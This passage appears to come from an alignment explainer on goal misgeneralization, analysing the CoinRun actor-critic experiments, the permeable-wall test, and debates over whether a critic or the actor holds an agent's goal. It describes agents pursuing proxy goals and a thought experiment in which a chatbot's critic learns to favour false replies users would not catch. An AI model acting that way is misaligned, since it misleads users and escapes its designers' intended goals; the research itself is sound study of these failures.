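| Earlier in level, coin visible | No | High | Lower |
| Earlier in level, no coin | Yes | Lower | Lower |

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average predictions for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The averages were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. This matches the last column of the table.

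Discounting explains only a small part of why the end of the level was a useful cue in training. An agent certain to collect the coin on its 35th step has an expected return of about 9.67, compared with 10 for an agent one step away. Danger probably matters more, because an agent at the start of a level may still die before reaching the coin and earn nothing, while an agent that can see the end wall has already survived most of the level.

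The critic's high predictions at the end of a level without a coin are clearly errors. This actor does not turn back for a coin it has missed, so its true expected return there is about zero. The critic's insensitivity to coins earlier in the level is harder to judge. This actor often runs past the coin, so even an accurate critic would not treat a visible coin as a certain reward.

To see which parts of the screen mattered, the researchers mapped how strongly the critic's prediction responded to small changes in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and obstacles sometimes stood out too. The researchers warn that these maps alone can't rule out some influence from the coin. The averages are better evidence of this because they compare the critic's actual predictions with and without the coin.

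### A wall the agent could pass through

In the next test, the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

An agent that acted on the critic's predictions would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues therefore concluded that the actor had learned "move right" and the critic "move to the wall". They call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and the actor's goal did not match the critic's.

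The critic in this experiment did not track reward. The researchers suggest that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values, but they did not observe such a case.

The result leaves little doubt about what this agent does at the wall. If the 114 passages were independent, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, a stopping rate above about 2.6%. They are much weaker evidence about agents from other training runs. The researchers report that agents ran past the coin consistently across several runs, but that finding is about the actors, not what the critics had learned.

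### What training could teach about the far side

Every successful training episode ended at the coin, and the wall was solid. Neither the actor nor the critic had any data from beyond the wall, so both were extrapolating there.

For the actor, "move right" and "move to the wall" led to the same action all the way to the coin. The two rules differed only after the agent arrived, when the episode was already over, so the actor was never trained to stop. The test is therefore strong evidence that the actor doesn't stop at the wall, but weaker evidence that its goal is to get as far right as possible. It may have kept repeating the action that had always worked near the end of a level.

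The critic's prediction may have peaked just before the wall and fallen beyond it because the wall was now behind the agent, or because the screen no longer looked like anything from training. In both cases, the view just before the wall was the one that had most reliably come before a reward.

The critic's predictions also could not affect the agent's behaviour during the test, because training had ended and only the actor chose actions. In the corridor with a gap in the end wall, a critic that depends on the distance to cell 5 predicts 1.11 there, 1 in cell 6 and 0.9 in cell 7. If training resumed with λ = 0 and these predictions stayed fixed, a step from cell 6 back to cell 5 would have a TD error of 0.9 × 1.11 − 1, or about 0. A step on to cell 7 would have a TD error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The actor would gradually learn to turn back towards the old wall. In real training, the critic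 would also learn that there was no longer any reward at the old wall. The mismatch in CoinRun could last because neither the actor nor the critic was still learning.

### Several explanations fit

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn one pattern over another when the data allow both. This is a reasonable description of the result, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the actor and critic had different final layers, training targets and update rules, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

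One possible cause is that ranking actions takes less information than predicting returns. Apart from jumping and dodging, the actor mostly just had to move right, while the critic needed information about how close the agent was to the reward and how safe it was. But this doesn't explain why the critic relied on the wall, since the coin would have been just as informative.

The actor may also have stopped learning sooner than the critic, once it nearly always moved right. The difference could also be due to chance, because the final layers of the actor and critic started from different random weights and training did not determine what either should output beyond the wall.

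An error in the critic is less likely to have passed to the actor through GAE, because the critic's reliance on the wall caused no errors while the coin was always beside the wall. The actor also did not behave as if it had acquired the critic's preference for the wall.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by training several agents and changing one thing at a time, such as λ or the shared layers. They could also train new critics on episodes played by the trained actor. If these critics also gave their highest predictions at the wall, researchers would not need the interaction between actor and critic during training to explain the critic's proxy.

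### Moving the coin in 2% of training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents far less likely to miss the coin and run to the end in the test, and larger percentages made this even less likely.

The network could therefore recognize the coin and steer towards it, but the original agent lacked experience in which doing so made a difference. An agent that ignored the coin in those 2% of levels would have lost at most 2% of the available reward. According to the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training that stops this close to the best return can produce a policy that pursues the proxy completely, although this mostly did not happen in CoinRun.

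These levels would also correct the critic, because the agent would sometimes collect a coin far from the wall and sometimes reach the wall without earning anything. But the published results for these agents cover only their behaviour, so they don't show whether the critics began to respond to the coin, or whether they did so before the actors.

A little variety in training is not always enough to stop an agent from relying on a proxy. In the maze experiment, the cheese was originally always in the upper right corner. When the researchers varied its position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, whereas running to the end of a CoinRun level with the coin elsewhere usually earned nothing.

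### Later experiments did not repeat the wall test

A limited search of papers and websites found no 2025 or 2026 replication of the permeable-wall test, so the evidence that an actor and critic can learn different proxies in this way still comes mainly from one experiment.

Other researchers have reproduced the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a website about the same kind of failure, has videos of another CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level after training on levels where the coin was always at the end. The site describes the videos as cherry-picked, and they do not show what the agent's critic predicted.

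A follow-up to a different experiment gives reason for caution about drawing conclusions from a single agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time, which suggested a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. These agents had learned to detect the object through one particular colour channel of the image, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the training with a different random seed could change the preference.

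Brown and Young found the opposite in their own mazes, where shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. If such preferences depend on the seed and on image details, the critic in another training run on CoinRun might rely on something other than the wall. The actor's habit of moving right seems less likely to vary, because moving right leads to the coin in every training level.

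### Does the critic hold the agent's goal?

If the actor and critic favour different outcomes, it is unclear which of them, if either, represents the agent's goal. Writers on AI alignment disagree about this, partly because they have different kinds of agent in mind.

In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Seth Herd argues that human preferences may come largely from a part of the brain that works like a critic. The evidence is mostly from animals. If a red light comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system gradually learns to respond to the light. If food follows the light only half the time, the response is about half as large, much as a learned prediction of reward would be. Herd extends this idea to abstract values such as freedom, but acknowledges that there is no direct data on how the system works in such cases.

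Herd sees a practical advantage in an AI agent whose critic governs its behaviour. Developers could prompt the agent to represent an idea such as human flourishing, then raise the value the critic assigns to it. They would adjust the agent's goals in one place instead of rewarding its behaviour and guessing what it had learned. Herd adds that developers would still have to decide which goals to give the agent, and that its values might shift later.

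*Advanced Intro to AI Alignment* (Towards Keeperhood, 2026) takes a similar position and describes a chatbot in which an actor proposes a reply, a model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic scores the result. If the score is high, the chatbot sends the reply. If not, the actor looks for a better one. In this design, the critic "determines the goals of the AI".

Even so, the critic's goal may not be the one its designers intended. Towards Keeperhood describes a thought experiment in which people reward a chatbot for honest answers. The critic could learn to give low scores to replies that contradict what the model represents as true. But a false reply sometimes goes unnoticed and earns a high reward, so the critic would predict reward better by giving low scores to replies the user would think are false. In CoinRun, the wall and the coin predicted reward equally well, whereas this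 proxy predicts it better than honesty does.

### The case for the actor's habits

A reader who replied to Herd used heroin as a counterexample. Taking the drug would strongly activate the reader's reward system, but the reader does not want to take it. On this view, the aversion is a habit the actor learned. The critic helped shape that habit over many years, but someone who examined only the critic would not find it.

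Part of this disagreement is about terms. Heroin might produce a large reward, but a critic predicts reward from past experience, and a person who has never taken heroin has no experience of it to learn from. A critic could therefore predict a low reward for something that would be very rewarding.

The broader argument does not depend on this example. Early in learning, a critic may assign value to small steps that lead the actor towards more useful behaviour, but those steps need not become the actor's eventual goal.

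Herd agreed that the actor controls much of human behaviour, and that when people act out of habit, the critic may not be involved until the action is over. But Herd argued that the critic had trained those habits and so remained in charge, "minus generalization errors". Herd also argued that the critic is directly in charge when a person imagines the outcome of a plan before acting. For example, someone who thinks about withdrawal and addiction will take into account the low value the critic assigns to those outcomes.

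The exception for generalization errors matters because it covers what happened at the permeable wall. The critic had helped to train the actor, and the two were consistent enough in ordinary levels. But they favoured different outcomes in a situation that training had never included, which is where people most need to know an agent's goal.

Brown and Young provide some evidence that earlier training continues to influence a policy. They trained agents to reach one kind of object and then trained them to reach another. After the second stage, the agents still tended to pursue features of the first object, even when those features were irrelevant to the second task. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. The critics may have retained similar preferences too.

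### How planning changes the answer

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we know how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose the corridor agent has passed through the gap and is in cell 6. Its actor steps right 99% of the time, but its critic gives a higher prediction for cell 5 than for cell 7. The agent also has a model that correctly predicts where each step leads.

| How the agent chooses its next step | Chance that it turns back to cell 5 |
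|---|---|
| It draws one action from the actor | 1% |
| The actor proposes 4 actions and the critic's predictions decide between them | 4% |
| The actor proposes 100 actions and the critic's predictions decide between them | 63% |
| The critic's predictions decide between all possible actions | 100% |

The second and third rows assume that the actor draws each proposal independently, so the chance that at least one is a left step is 1 − 0.99⁴ for four proposals and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Because the critic can only choose among the actor's proposals, an agent can use its critic for every decision and still mostly take the actions its actor favours. The chatbot described by Towards Keeperhood would have the same limit if its actor rarely proposed the replies its critic would score highest.

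If the developers replaced this critic with one that tracks the coin, which is in cell 2, an agent that compares all possible actions would turn round and collect it. An agent that draws its actions from the actor would keep walking right unless training resumed. Herd's proposal to edit an agent's goals through its critic would therefore work immediately for an agent that plans thoroughly, but not for an ordinary PPO agent.

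*Towards Keeperhood* notes that current language models do not have separate actor, model and critic components. Developers who train such models with PPO use a critic during training but often keep only the actor. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation on Live IOS Apps* (2026) describes an agent trained this way to operate phone apps. Its developers discarded the critic after training, so the finished agent's goal could not be stored in it.

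That critic still affected what the actor learned. When the developers trained the actor and critic together from the start, errors in the critic's early predictions dominated the advantage estimates, and the actor made large, disruptive updates. They solved this in much the same way as Yuan and colleagues, by training the critic on observed returns before the actor began to learn.
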